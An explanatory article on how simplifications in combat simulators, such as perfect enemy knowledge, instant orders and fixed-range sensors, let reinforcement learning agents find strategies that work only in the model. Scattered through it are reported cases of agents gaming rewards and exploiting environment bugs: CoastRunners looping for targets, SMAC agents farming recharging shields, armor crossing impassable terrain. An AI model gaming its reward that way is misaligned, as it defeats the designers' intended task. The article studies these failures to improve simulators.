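# Fidelity gaps in combat simulators that learning agents exploit

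## How combat simulators simplify war and how learning agents find the gaps

A combat simulator is a computer program that calculates the course and outcome of a battle from rules for movement, detection, fire and losses. Armed forces use such programs to train headquarters staffs, compare plans and study new weapons. Researchers also use them to train learning agents, which are programs that improve their choices by trial and error to raise a numerical score. These agents fight only inside the simulator. If its rules leave out mud and fuel shortages, an agent can score well with a strategy that either would ruin. A fidelity gap is a difference between the simulator and real combat that changes which strategies win.

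Every combat simulator simplifies war. *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation* (Tolk, 2019) defines a model as a purposeful simplification of a perception of reality, and validation as a check of its accuracy for an intended use. The intended use matters because a simulator for staff exercises has to handle officers who plan more or less as their doctrine taught them. A learning agent may fight hundreds of thousands of battles in the same simulator, and no doctrine keeps its plans close to those the designers had in mind.

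### What the simulator computes

Tolk reduces combat models to moving, looking, shooting and communicating. Many programs simulate these in a loop, with each pass covering a short period of battle, though the order varies.

Simulators base movement on a map divided into cells, often squares or hexagons, each with properties such as height and cover. Some simulators look up a unit's speed in a precomputed table. Others calculate it as the simulation runs, sometimes from many factors. The US Army's mobility model uses vehicle weight, braking, soil strength, slope, season, vegetation and the driver's tolerance for being shaken.

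Detection starts from the ground truth, the simulator's exact record of every unit's position and state. The simplest design gives every unit access to all of it. A slightly more complex one uses a cookie-cutter sensor, which detects everything within a fixed range and nothing beyond it. More careful models check whether a hill blocks the view, whether the target gives off anything the sensor can pick up, and whether the target stands out enough from the background.

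For a direct-fire weapon such as a tank gun, the standard formula multiplies the probability of a hit by the probability that a hit kills. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, for example, one shot kills with probability 0.3. The chance of at least one kill in n shots is 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ, or about 0.66 for three shots. For artillery, the program may divide the lethal area of one shell by the area in which the target lies. Neither formula has a term for crew exhaustion, though a designer can work it into the probabilities.

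Then the program subtracts the losses. Some simulators distinguish a tank that can no longer move from one that can no longer fire, while others keep a single points total for each vehicle. When one counter on the map represents a whole unit, many programs still use the Lanchester equations of 1916, which calculate average rates of loss from the strengths of the two sides. The program then sends messages to the units that can receive them, advances the clock and repeats the loop.

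Each of these steps can be simulated with a simple model or with a detailed one that takes more computation. The simple model usually errs in the same direction every time, and an agent can learn to rely on such a regular error. A cookie-cutter sensor, for example, never misses a target at close range. One program often combines several simplifications. *BVR Sim* (2026), a recent open simulator for training agents in air combat, lists simplified radar and missile parameters, along with incomplete treatment of electronic warfare, communications, terrain masking, weather and countermeasures. Its developers intend it for research and don't claim that it is operationally accurate.

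### How an agent learns inside one

Most of the agents in this field use reinforcement learning. The agent receives an observation, which may be a picture of the map or a list of numbers, and chooses an action. The simulator runs forward a little and returns a new observation together with a reward, the number the agent is trained to maximize. The rule that the agent has learned for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

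V = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Training gradually changes the policy so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely.

A learning agent starts by trying actions at random because it has not yet learned what works. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, usually known as SMAC, of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In its experiments, the agents at first acted entirely at random. The share of random actions fell to 5 percent over the first 50,000 steps and stayed there for the rest of training. Through these remaining random actions, an agent can discover both good and bad moves that no officer would attempt.

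An agent interacts with a simulator through a narrow interface. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) uses Atlatl, a combat model on a hexagonal map from the US Naval Postgraduate School, which has a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. One command resets the battle, and another passes in an action and advances the game. Through an interface like this, the agent can learn the goal of the battle only from the reward and how war works only from the observation that follows each action.

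### Why training favours simple simulators

Real combat provides far too little data to learn from. In the RAND Corporation study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked at missions to suppress enemy air defenses, in which aircraft attack or blind surface-to-air missile sites. They noted that air forces have flown very few such missions compared with the number of examples machine learning normally uses, and that virtually all of them succeeded. An agent that learned from those records would see almost no failures.

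Agents therefore have to train on enormous numbers of simulated battles. The best figures come from *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), in which US Army Research Laboratory researchers trained agents on a brigade attack called TigerClaw. They built the scenario in both StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator. The StarCraft version ran 8 million training steps, or about 12,800 battles, a day on 35 processors. The researchers still found this too slow, because their agents needed more than 40 million steps, so one training run would take at least five days.

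OpSim produced 212,000 battles in 44 hours on 39 parallel workers, or about one battle every 29 seconds per worker. A TigerClaw mission lasts about eight hours in real time, so if the training battles ran to full length, the agent went through more than 190 years of simulated fighting. OpSim, a military program, was also much faster than the game engine, so game engines are not always the faster choice. Speed depends on how much the program computes for each battle. Every extra check on soil or radio reception adds computation, which training repeats at each of tens of millions of steps.

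Zhang and colleagues at RAND faced the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. They connected learning software to AFSIM, a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator, and also used a fast, simplified stand-in for it. The missions were highly simplified, but the agents still learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of a jammer's or decoy's effect on a missile site. The researchers could not say how much computation it would take to train with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites, and they recommended tuning simulations to balance speed against real-world accuracy. Atlatl goes much further in favoring speed. According to Black, its combat model is deliberately simplistic, to allow quick experiments that would be impossible with operational or high-fidelity systems.

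Faster computers have not removed the pressure to simplify. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes a framework that simulates tactical plans in near real time, but still reports prohibitive training times when reinforcement learning alone generates the plans. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) cites several studies in which agents that did well in small combat scenarios did poorly in larger ones. Both problems push researchers toward small battles with simple rules, where fidelity gaps are likely to be widest.

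### Why optimization seeks out error

A simulator with small errors is often good enough for estimating how one ordinary plan will fare. It is less reliable for finding the best plan, because the search is more likely to select plans that perform better in the simulator than they would in combat.

Suppose that 10 policies are equally good in real combat, and that the simulator's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the policy with the highest score will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 policies, the overestimate rises to about 3.2 points, even though the simulator is no less accurate and the policies are no better. The overestimate keeps growing as the number of policies increases, but ever more slowly.

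Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the best of 1,000 will score about 4.6 points above the average, and half of that difference will be real. Searching in a flawed simulator can therefore find better policies but greatly overestimate how much better they are.

Training differs from this picture of independent draws in two ways, with opposite effects. Similar policies share their errors, so a thousand near-copies are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent draws. But reward guides a learning agent's search. When a quirk of the rules increases the agent's reward, the next update makes the actions behind it more likely, and the agent tries similar actions in later battles. The agent can also benefit from the same error repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unearned bonus of 0.1 on every step adds 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) =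 10 points to a policy's value.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, put the problem in general form. A simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average, they point out, and still fail on a single crucial transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong target. They would choose the simulator M̂ that comes closest to the real world M under the worst policy π anyone could find:

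minimize over M̂ the maximum over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

V(π, M) is the value of the policy π in the real world, and V(π, M̂) is its value in the simulator. They also prove that finding this worst policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. The method that trains an agent to win would therefore work equally well for training one to find the simulator's faults.

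Dann and colleagues write about simulators that a program learns from data, and their experiments use small control tasks. Most combat simulators are handwritten, but the argument should still apply to them, since it depends only on the difference between two values of the same policy. An agent that trains to win gains only from simulator errors in its favor. If the simulator wrongly penalizes a sound tactic, the agent drops the tactic, and its finished policy doesn't show the loss.

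The same paper explains why many omissions do no harm. Suppose a simulator of a room leaves out the static on a television. It would poorly predict what a camera in the room would record, but if the static has no bearing on the task, every policy has the same value with or without it, and the simulator is perfect for training. A combat simulator can likewise omit the color of the trucks, but it can't safely omit their fuel use if some strategy wins only because the trucks never run out.

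### A gap in the world or a flaw in the reward

An agent sometimes learns a bad strategy because the designer rewarded the wrong thing, even though the simulated world is adequate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems, distinguishes this problem from a fidelity gap by how each is fixed. A flawed reward can generally be fixed by changing what earns points, but a fidelity gap requires someone to remove a bug from the environment or enforce a limit that the designers had taken for granted.

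In the Army Research Laboratory's early experiments, an agent sent armor across ground that was supposed to be impassable. The flaw was in the simulated world, since no sensible reward would have made the crossing legitimate. Goecks and colleagues found that their agents would sacrifice units when this raised the final score, which is closer to a pure reward problem. They had included a penalty for losses but found it hard to balance against the other goals.

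Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment often act together. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent never finished the race but circled a lagoon forever, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The reward was for hitting targets instead of winning, but the exploit also depended on the targets reappearing and the lagoon having room to turn. In SMAC, agents similarly let enemy shields recharge so that they could earn more reward by damaging them again. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two categories fuzzy, since the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

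Atlatl's scoring rule shows how hard it can be to tell a flaw in the simulated world from a flaw in the reward. A side earns points in each phase for every town it controls, and it keeps control after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters. An agent could in principle enter a town, move on and keep earning points. The flaw could be that the simulator lets a side hold a town without a garrison, or that the reward gives points for towns the side no longer occupies. Changing either would fix the problem. This exploit is an inference from the rule, and it would benefit the agent only where the enemy was slow to retake the town.

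A model-only strategy scores well because of a fidelity gap and loses its advantage when the gap is closed. Researchers can test for one by changing the suspect rule and rerunning the battles with the same policy. They also need a baseline, because a harsher rule can lower every score. In an invented example, an agent wins 80 percent of its battles with unlimited ammunition, and a scripted commander wins 60 percent. If the figures fall to 50 and 40 once ammunition can run out, the agent still leads, so its strategy did not depend on unlimited ammunition. If they fall to 35 and 40, the agent has lost its lead and the strategy was model-only. Passing the test shows only that a strategy does not depend on the rule that was changed, and the repaired simulator will have other gaps.

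### Two test-beds: SMAC and TigerClaw

SMAC is a set of 14 small battles for research on teamwork between agents. It is not presented as a model of real war. Some battles have equal armies, and others are lopsided, such as 5 marines against 6, or 6 Zealots (a melee unit) against 24 Zerglings (small, fast creatures). Each unit on the learning side has its own agent. The enemy follows the game's built-in script, which orders an attack at the start of every battle.

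Each agent sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot within a radius of 6. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living unit it sees. A teammate outside the sight radius looks the same as a dead one. The agent can move in four directions, attack a particular enemy within range, or stop; medical units heal instead of attacking. During training, the learning algorithm may also use the full state of the map, but in test battles each agent must act only on its own observations.

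The default reward gives agents points for damage dealt and enemy units killed, with a bonus for victory. A sparser option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend the default so that results remain comparable, but they measure final performance by the share of battles won. The agents are therefore rewarded for something somewhat different from what the researchers want.

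TigerClaw is much closer to a military problem. A Blue brigade must cross a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points, then neutralize a Red force and take control of certain places. For the StarCraft II version, Goecks and colleagues altered the game's fictional units to approximate real ones, turning Siege Tanks into armor and Marines into infantry. They took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the operations order. They estimated damage and health, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides, so the number of tanks needed to destroy another tank depends partly on game balance.

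One agent commands the whole Blue force. It receives 20 map images and 13 numbers, and outputs an order and a point on the screen. Either a script or the game's built-in opponent, which attacks all out, controls Red. The agent gains 10 points when Blue crosses the wadi or destroys a Red unit, and loses 10 when Blue retreats across the wadi or loses a unit. The trained agent did slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units, though the human fought only 10 battles.

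In OpSim, the agent works from a list of 17 numbers, including damage, fuel, ammunition, perceived enemies and distance to the goal. It chooses from 12 simple actions, such as moving forward, firing or calling for artillery.

| Event | StarCraft II version | OpSim version |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Own unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
| Enemy unit damaged | none | +0.5 |
| Own unit damaged | none | −0.5 |
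| Progress | +10 for crossing the wadi, −10 for retreating | −0.01 per km from the goal, at every step |

The last line of the OpSim reward penalizes delay. At 10 km from the goal the penalty is 0.1 per step, so waiting there for ten steps reduces the reward as much as a destroyed unit does. Whether this would suit a real commander depends on the mission, and improving OpSim's physics would not change the trade-off.

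Against OpSim's rule-based commander, the learning agent cut average Blue losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It did so by fighting only with the companies that had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles and keeping its weaker units out of contact. This could be sound tactics, or it could depend on some simplification in OpSim that makes those companies too strong or too easy to use without support. Finding out which would take new battles with the suspect rules changed, because the casualty figures are consistent with both explanations.

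## Perfect knowledge of the enemy and instant control of one's own side

A commander in a real battle knows the enemy mainly through reports. The tanks a scout counts at a crossroads may have left by the time the message reaches headquarters. Two observers may report the same company as two companies, or a drone operator may mistake a decoy for a missile launcher. The picture a force builds from such reports is called its perceived truth. Ground truth is the simulator's own record, which has none of these faults.

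Military simulators can keep the two apart. AFSIM, which the RAND researchers used, has algorithms for tracking objects and for correlating and merging sensor data, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's product sheet, *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling*. It can also represent fog of war, the uncertainty that commanders have about what is happening. In *Exploring Fog of War Concepts in Wargame Scenarios*, Tryhorn (2021) built a tool that adds fog to AFSIM's sensors and communications, and found that errors in position affected how often missions succeeded. But simulators can also run without fog.

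### How ground truth reaches an agent

An agent gets perfect knowledge of the enemy most directly through its observations. A problem is partially observable when the agent cannot see the whole state. SMAC formally qualifies because its agents see nothing beyond their sight radius, but within that radius they receive exact values that are never late or wrong. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) argue in *SMACv2* that SMAC hides little important information from its agents. Its units can see farther than they can shoot and the two teams start close together, so a team can advance and attack whatever comes into view.

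More ground truth does not always help an agent learn. Black compared an Atlatl agent that observed the whole map with one whose view gave less weight to distant areas, and the second had the better learning curve. But the second agent's view was still a simplified version of the true positions, which no unit had to scout for.

Agents also get ground truth through a shared team view. In StarCraft II, a player immediately sees whatever any friendly unit sees, so the TigerClaw agent learns of a company's sighting without the company having to report it. OpSim is stricter because the enemies an agent perceives depend on each unit's own sensors, as Goecks and colleagues describe.

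Even the list of permitted actions can leak information. In SMAC, an agent can always favor attacking and rely on the program to rule out targets beyond its range. Ellis and colleagues found that hiding enemies from some members of a team made little difference until they removed the list of permitted actions.

The least visible route is the training signal, which may use the full state, as in SMAC, even when the agents cannot. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, use a standard puzzle, Dec-Tiger, to show what can go wrong. Two agents face two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. On each turn, an agent can open a door or listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. If both agents open the safe door, they gain 20 points. They lose 50 if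 both open the tiger's door and 100 if they open different doors.

With four turns available, the best strategy averages 4.8 points. Agents whose training signal used the true state averaged about −15. They had learned to open the same door immediately, without listening, which gives an average of (20 − 50) ÷ 2 = −15. The signal was calculated as if they knew where the tiger was, so listening seemed to lose points for no benefit. When Phan and colleagues replaced the true state in training with a summary of what the agents remembered, the average rose to about zero.

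### What an agent stops doing when it knows everything

Dec-Tiger is a small case of a general rule about the value of information. Let R(s, a) be the reward for action a when the true situation is s. Then:

value with ground truth = average over s of [the best R(s, a) for that s]

value without it = the best, over all a, of [the average of R(s, a) over s]

The upper value is never smaller than the lower one, and the difference between them is the most that scouting could be worth. An agent that already sees the true situation has the upper value, so it can gain nothing from a scouting mission and can lose time and vehicles. Training should therefore remove scouting from its policy.

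A commander who doesn't know which of three roads the enemy will take keeps some companies in reserve. If the simulator shows the agent that the enemy column is on the northern road, those companies are more useful there from the start. Decoy launchers don't fool an agent that can read each unit's true type. And if the simulator accepts any unit's coordinates as an artillery target, the agent can shell a headquarters that none of its own troops have found.

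Agents' failure to gather information is documented in Dec-Tiger, which isn't a combat simulator. The claims about reserves, decoys and unlocated targets are inferences from the rules, and they apply only where an agent can read the relevant information.

The opponent may have ground truth too. StarCraft II's strongest built-in opponent uses information unavailable to players, according to Goecks and colleagues. An agent trained only against such an opponent would gain nothing by hiding its movements, so it could drop concealment just as it drops scouting.

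### An attack on hour-old positions

In an example with invented numbers, a Red company holds a village, and Blue can either shell the village and attack at once or send scouts first. If Blue attacks at once and Red is still in the village when the shells land, Blue wins 90 percent of the time. If Red has moved, the shells hit empty houses, Red strikes Blue from the flank, and Blue wins only 30 percent of the time. Sending scouts first gives Red time to dig in, but the scouts find Red wherever it is, and Blue wins 75 percent of the time whether or not Red has moved.

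In a simulator that gives exact positions, the immediate attack wins 90 percent of battles and the scouting plan wins 75 percent, so an agent will learn to skip the scouts. If Blue's information is instead an hour old and Red leaves the village within an hour half the time, the immediate attack wins 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent, 15 points less than the scouting plan. The immediate attack is a model-only strategy, and it wins less often than the scouting plan whenever the chance that Red has moved exceeds one in four.

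### Experiments that delay, corrupt or hide information

In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how late information affects agents in SMAC. They trained agents with no delay, then tested them with data on enemies and teammates that was 2 to 8 steps old. Each agent's data on its own unit stayed current. They also trained agents with delays, using aids such as a network that estimated the present situation from old data and a teacher that had trained on shorter delays. The table gives the percentage of battles won, over 1,280 test battles per setting.

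| Battle | Training | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | without delay | 99.7 | 64.6 | 26.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| | with delay and aids | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| 5 marines against 6 | without delay | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | with delay and aids | 86.3 | 85.2 | 79.9 | 65.2 | 51.8 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | without delay | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
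| | with delay and aids | 94.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 19.5 | 6.2 |

With five marines against six, a two-step delay cut the original agents' win rate from 85 percent to zero. Agents trained with delayed information won 85 percent of the time under the same delay, so the battle was still winnable and the original agents had failed because they depended on fresh data. In the Hydralisk battle with an eight-step delay, even the agents trained with delays won only 6 percent of the time, so the delay itself had probably made that battle too hard.

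These collapses do not prove that the original agents had found an exploit, because a neural network can also fail when its input looks unfamiliar. One group of agents that had trained with delays won 58 percent of the marine battles when the information was current and 80 percent when it was two steps old. They did worse with better information, so part of any drop comes from the mismatch between training and testing. Retraining with delays does not always fix the problem. Marine teams that trained this way without the aids won less than 1 percent of their battles.

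False information has a similar effect. Phan and colleagues made a version of SMAC called MessySMAC, which reverses the sign of the measured values in an agent's observation with a probability of 15 percent and starts each battle with 10 random steps. MAPPO, a widely used training method that relies on the true state, won between 61 and 90 percent of battles on five of six ordinary SMAC maps, but made notable progress on only one of the six MessySMAC versions. Those versions change both the noise and the starting positions, but Phan and colleagues also varied the noise alone, and the average win rates of all four methods they compared fell as it rose. A reversed sign can put an enemy on the wrong side of the observer, whereas real reports are more likely to be late or a few hundred meters out.

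Ellis and colleagues tested the effect of hidden information in battles between six agents and five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy could keep seeing it, but each teammate had only a set chance of ever seeing it. When every teammate could see every enemy, some teams won nearly all their battles. When only the first observer could, they struggled to get even modest results. Giving teammates a 50 percent chance helped very little, perhaps because a team can't concentrate its fire on an enemy that half its members can't see.

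The thickness of the fog also matters. In one setting of *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026), all six training runs of a standard agent scored below 2.0 points in thick fog. The worst scored 1.17, compared with 2.08 for the worst run in thin fog. When the researchers added a component that estimates the hidden opponent's position, every thick-fog run scored above 2.0. In the settings where training was unstable, most of that gain remained even after they blanked out the estimate, which suggests that the component mainly made training steadier.

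Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, ran TigerClaw experiments with and without fog of war but did not report the results separately. It is therefore unclear whether better information contributed to the agent's slight advantage over a human player.

Agents can learn to fight with hidden information when the simulator includes it from the start. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a strategy game with fog of war, in which both players choose their moves at the same time. An earlier agent for the same game, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), received a record of what it had explored, which enemy positions it had uncovered and which areas it knew its opponent had seen, a memory that would be useless to an agent that sees everything.

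### Orders that arrive at once

Simulators often idealize orders as well as reports. In SMAC, for example, all the agents act on the same step. No order is lost or misread, and a brigade can turn around as quickly as a single tank. In a real force, a headquarters has to write and send the order, and each level below has to understand it and pass it on.

Instant control favors plans that depend on exact timing. A team can concentrate its fire on one enemy and switch to the next the moment the first one dies. It can also kite, which means drawing an enemy into a chase while staying far enough ahead to avoid most damage. On a larger scale, several companies can attack from different directions in the same minute.

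Some invented figures illustrate how delay affects such plans. If a pursuing vehicle gains 5 meters a second, a retreat order that arrives a minute late lets it close the gap by 300 meters. Suppose four companies are to attack together, and each receives its order at an independent random time within 30 minutes. The first and last orders then arrive an average of 30 × 3 ÷ 5 = 18 minutes apart, long enough for the enemy to fight the companies one at a time. Lost messages are just as damaging to a plan that needs every unit. If each order has a 95 percent chance of arriving, all ten orders in a plan arrive only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent of the time.

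These losses are inferred from arithmetic. Fu and colleagues made the closest measurements, but they delayed observations, not orders. The two kinds of delay can be mathematically equivalent for a single agent, but they point out that this does not hold for a team whose members' actions have separate delays. Their results also complicate the argument about timing. Three Stalkers have to kite to beat five Zealots, yet with information two steps old the agents still won 65 percent of those battles, while the marine teams won none of theirs.

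Order delay would also hurt TigerClaw's Blue force because Narayanan and colleagues altered its units so that they would neither attack nor defend themselves unless the agent told them to. This does little harm when orders are instant. With a delay of several minutes, a company under fire would sit still until its orders came, whereas real soldiers would shoot back or take cover. A realistic fix would have to add both the delay and the initiative subordinates use to cope with it.

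DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top competitive level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, played with limits on its view of the map and on how fast it could act. These limits made its matches against human players fairer, but its orders still went straight to the units rather than through a simulated chain of command.

### Sensors in recent air-combat simulators

Air combat studies still vary in how they treat sensors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies from 2019 to 2025. Its table lists no use of radar in 11 of them, including the second-placed entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest. Of the two studies from 2025, one models radar detection and lock-on, and the other has no radar.

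A simulator can include radar without the agent needing it to find the enemy. Several studies use WUKONG, a closed Chinese simulator in which the agent always knows where its opponent is and uses radar only to lock on and guide missiles. BVR Gym, an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, also keeps the enemy aircraft visible to the agent, but it does not track missiles for the agent after launch, so the agent has to infer the threat from its onboard sensors.

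Other designs withhold more information from the agent. B-ACE gives full information only inside a radar cone and does not let teammates share what they know about the enemy. One dogfighting study adds noise that grows with distance, and another allows communication only between aircraft within 6,000 feet of each other. BVR Sim, from 2026, still has only a simplified radar. Some of these gaps are hard for open research to fix because military radar performance is usually classified.

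### Whether better sensors and data links close the gap

One reply is that real forces are becoming more like the simulators. Pierron and Lahire describe a modern battlespace in which secure data links let aircraft share targeting information almost instantly. If reports arrive within seconds, an agent that expects to know current positions may not be far wrong.

The village example partly supports this reply. If Red's chance of leaving is constant over time, there is a 94 percent chance that it is still in the village after five minutes. The immediate attack then wins 87 percent of battles and is again better than scouting. It remains the better choice until the information is about 25 minutes old.

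But reports that arrive sooner over faster links can still be false. If 30 percent of Blue's reports come from decoys while Red waits elsewhere, the immediate attack wins 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 percent of the time even with no delay, which is less often than the scouting plan. Better links are a more convincing answer for a side's own units, which want their headquarters to know where they are, than for an enemy that is trying to hide.

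The enemy can also attack the link. Suppose jamming forces Blue to use hour-old positions in half its battles, while in the rest Blue has five-minute-old positions. A commander who always attacks immediately wins 73 percent of the battles. One who notices the jamming and sends out scouts in the jammed battles wins 81 percent overall, so the good link is still worth having. But an agent trained with a perfect link has had no reason to learn when to send scouts first. Pierron and Lahire report that many air-combat studies assume perfect or nearly perfect communication within a team, and that the algorithms in these studies have not yet been tested against interference, intermittent contact or deliberate radio silence.

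## Sensors that see everything inside a circle and nothing outside it

Even a simulator that hides the enemy until a sensor finds it needs a rule for when that happens. The cheapest rule is the cookie-cutter sensor's. At a distance r from a sensor with range R, the probability of detection is:

p(r) = 1 if r ≤ R, and 0 if r > R

*Hybrid High-Fidelity Modeling of Radar Scenarios Using Atemporal, Discrete-Event, and Time-Step Simulation* (Cheng, 2016) explains that simulating a sensor that detects everything inside a circle and nothing outside it takes very little computation. The program calculates when the target will cross the perimeter, records a detection at that instant, and computes nothing more until the target leaves, when it drops the contact.

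A real sensor's chance of detecting an object falls gradually with distance and depends on many other factors. *Multisensor Target Acquisition Model Comparison* (Perri, 1977) reviewed detection models for the US Army. One of them, SCREEN, took into account the sensor's performance, the object's size, shape and contrast, the atmosphere and the terrain, then drew a random number to determine whether the sensor had detected the object. A human observer's attention also varies.

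For radar, the most important property of the target is its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal back. Cheng compares a flat plate facing the radar with a rounded cone pointing at it. Both present an area of 1 square meter, but the plate's cross-section is 1,000 square meters and the cone's is 0.001. A radar's maximum range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar could detect the plate from about 32 times as far away as the cone.

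Detection is also only the first step. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) separates it from recognition, citing the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar picks up ships as well as icebergs. Operators tell them apart by course and speed, which they work out by covering the same water more than once. A unit with a cookie-cutter sensor usually detects and identifies an object in the same instant.

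*A Methodology for Modeling Radar Detection Range in Air Combat Simulation* (Lum, 1989) gives some idea of how blurred the edge should be. Lum used TAC BRAWLER, a US Air Force simulator that recalculates the chance of detection on every pass of the radar. In repeated runs of the same approach by a small target, the radar first detected it at an average of 58 nautical miles, with a standard deviation of about 9. If those distances are roughly normally distributed, the radar would detect 42 percent of such targets before they came within 60 miles, while a cookie-cutter sensor with a 58-mile ring would detect none that far out.

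### How search theory reduces a sensor to one number

The cookie-cutter sensor has a respectable justification in search theory, the mathematics of looking for things. The Coast Guard text, which draws mostly on the mathematician B. O. Koopman's work, calls it the definite range model.

Suppose a target passes a sensor on a straight course, and x is the closest distance between them. The lateral range curve p(x) gives the chance that the sensor detects the target at some point during the pass. The area under the curve is the sweep width:

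W = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over both sides of the sensor

A cookie-cutter sensor detects every target that passes within a distance R on either side, so its sweep width is 2R. Any other sensor with the same sweep width detects the same number of targets on average when they are spread evenly across its path.

Sweep width also gives the chance of finding a target somewhere in an area A. A searcher moving at speed V for a time t sweeps an area of WVt. Now cut the searcher's path into n short pieces and scatter them at random over A. Each piece misses the target with probability 1 − WVt/(nA), and all n miss with that probability raised to the power n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−WVt/A), so the chance of detection is:

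P = 1 − exp(−WVt/A)

For example, an aircraft with a sweep width of 20 km, flying at 200 km/h for five hours, sweeps 20,000 square kilometers. If the search area is the same size, the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. The chance is below 100 percent because a random path crosses some places twice and misses others.

The formula describes the sensor only by its sweep width, W. A modeler who replaces a complicated radar with a ring of the same sweep width will therefore get the right answer, as long as the target's path is unrelated to the sensor's position.

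### Targets that choose their route

Because a learning agent chooses its path, the shape of the curve matters as well as the area under it. The table compares three sensors, each with a sweep width of 20 km. The cookie-cutter sensor has a radius of 10 km. The weak sensor detects half of all targets that pass within 20 km. The third follows the inverse cube model, which the Coast Guard text describes for visual search from aircraft. Its chance of detecting a target at any moment falls with the cube of distance, because a distant object on the sea looks smaller and flatter from the air. Adding up those chances along a straight pass gives p(x) = 1 − exp(−W²/(4πx²)).

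| Closest distance | Cookie-cutter | Weak sensor | Inverse cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 100% | 50% | over 99% |
| 5 km | 100% | 50% | 72% |
| 8 km | 100% | 50% | 39% |
| 11 km | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| 15 km | 0% | 50% | 13% |
| 25 km | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In the middle of a corridor 40 km wide, the cookie-cutter sensor detects half the targets that cross at random places, and so does the weak sensor. But a target that knows where the cookie-cutter sensor is can cross 11 km to one side and never be detected. The weak sensor still detects half the targets, whatever route they choose. The inverse cube sensor comes in between, detecting about 42 percent of random crossers and 8 percent of those that stay at the edge of the corridor.

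Search theorists know about this problem, but much of their work concerns targets that aren't trying to hide. *The Theory of Search Games and Rendezvous* gives oil deposits and a fox in a forest as examples of the traditional target, which has no motives about when it is found, and then drops that assumption. Stone, Royset and Washburn's textbook on moving targets covers those that try to avoid detection only in a brief overview in the final chapter. A sweep width that works well for a lost boat may therefore poorly predict how a radar will perform against a learning agent.

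### A route just outside a 10 km ring

Suppose a drone has to get from one side of a radar site to the other, and the simulator gives the radar a detection radius of 10 km. The shortest safe route is a half-circle just outside that radius, about 32 km long, which takes a little over ten minutes at 50 meters a second. If the radar scans once every ten seconds, it has about 60 chances to detect the drone, and in the simulator it misses every time.

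Suppose the true chance of detection at that distance is 5 percent per look. If the looks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

So the simulator rates the route as perfectly safe, although the radar would detect the drone 95 times in 100. A wider detour at 20 km would take twice as long and give the radar about 126 looks. If the chance of detection per look is 0.1 percent at that distance, the drone's total risk of detection is 12 percent. In the simulator, both routes have zero risk, so any reward for saving time or fuel will push the agent toward the shorter, more dangerous one.

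An agent that learns to stay away from radars has learned something that also holds outside the simulator. The precision of its strategy makes sense only in the model, where it can fly 10.1 km from a radar without risk even though 9.9 km would be fatal.

The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the looks being independent. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treated the glimpses of a visual search as essentially independent trials, and stressed that his methods depended on this. Cheng makes a similar assumption for radar, letting the strength of the echo vary at random from one sweep to the next. But some causes of failure last much longer than one look. If the chance of detection per look is zero on half of all days because of haze and 10 percent on the others, the average is still 5 percent, but 60 looks detect the target only about half the time. In the extreme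 case, where one cause decides all 60 looks together, the chance stays at 5 percent.

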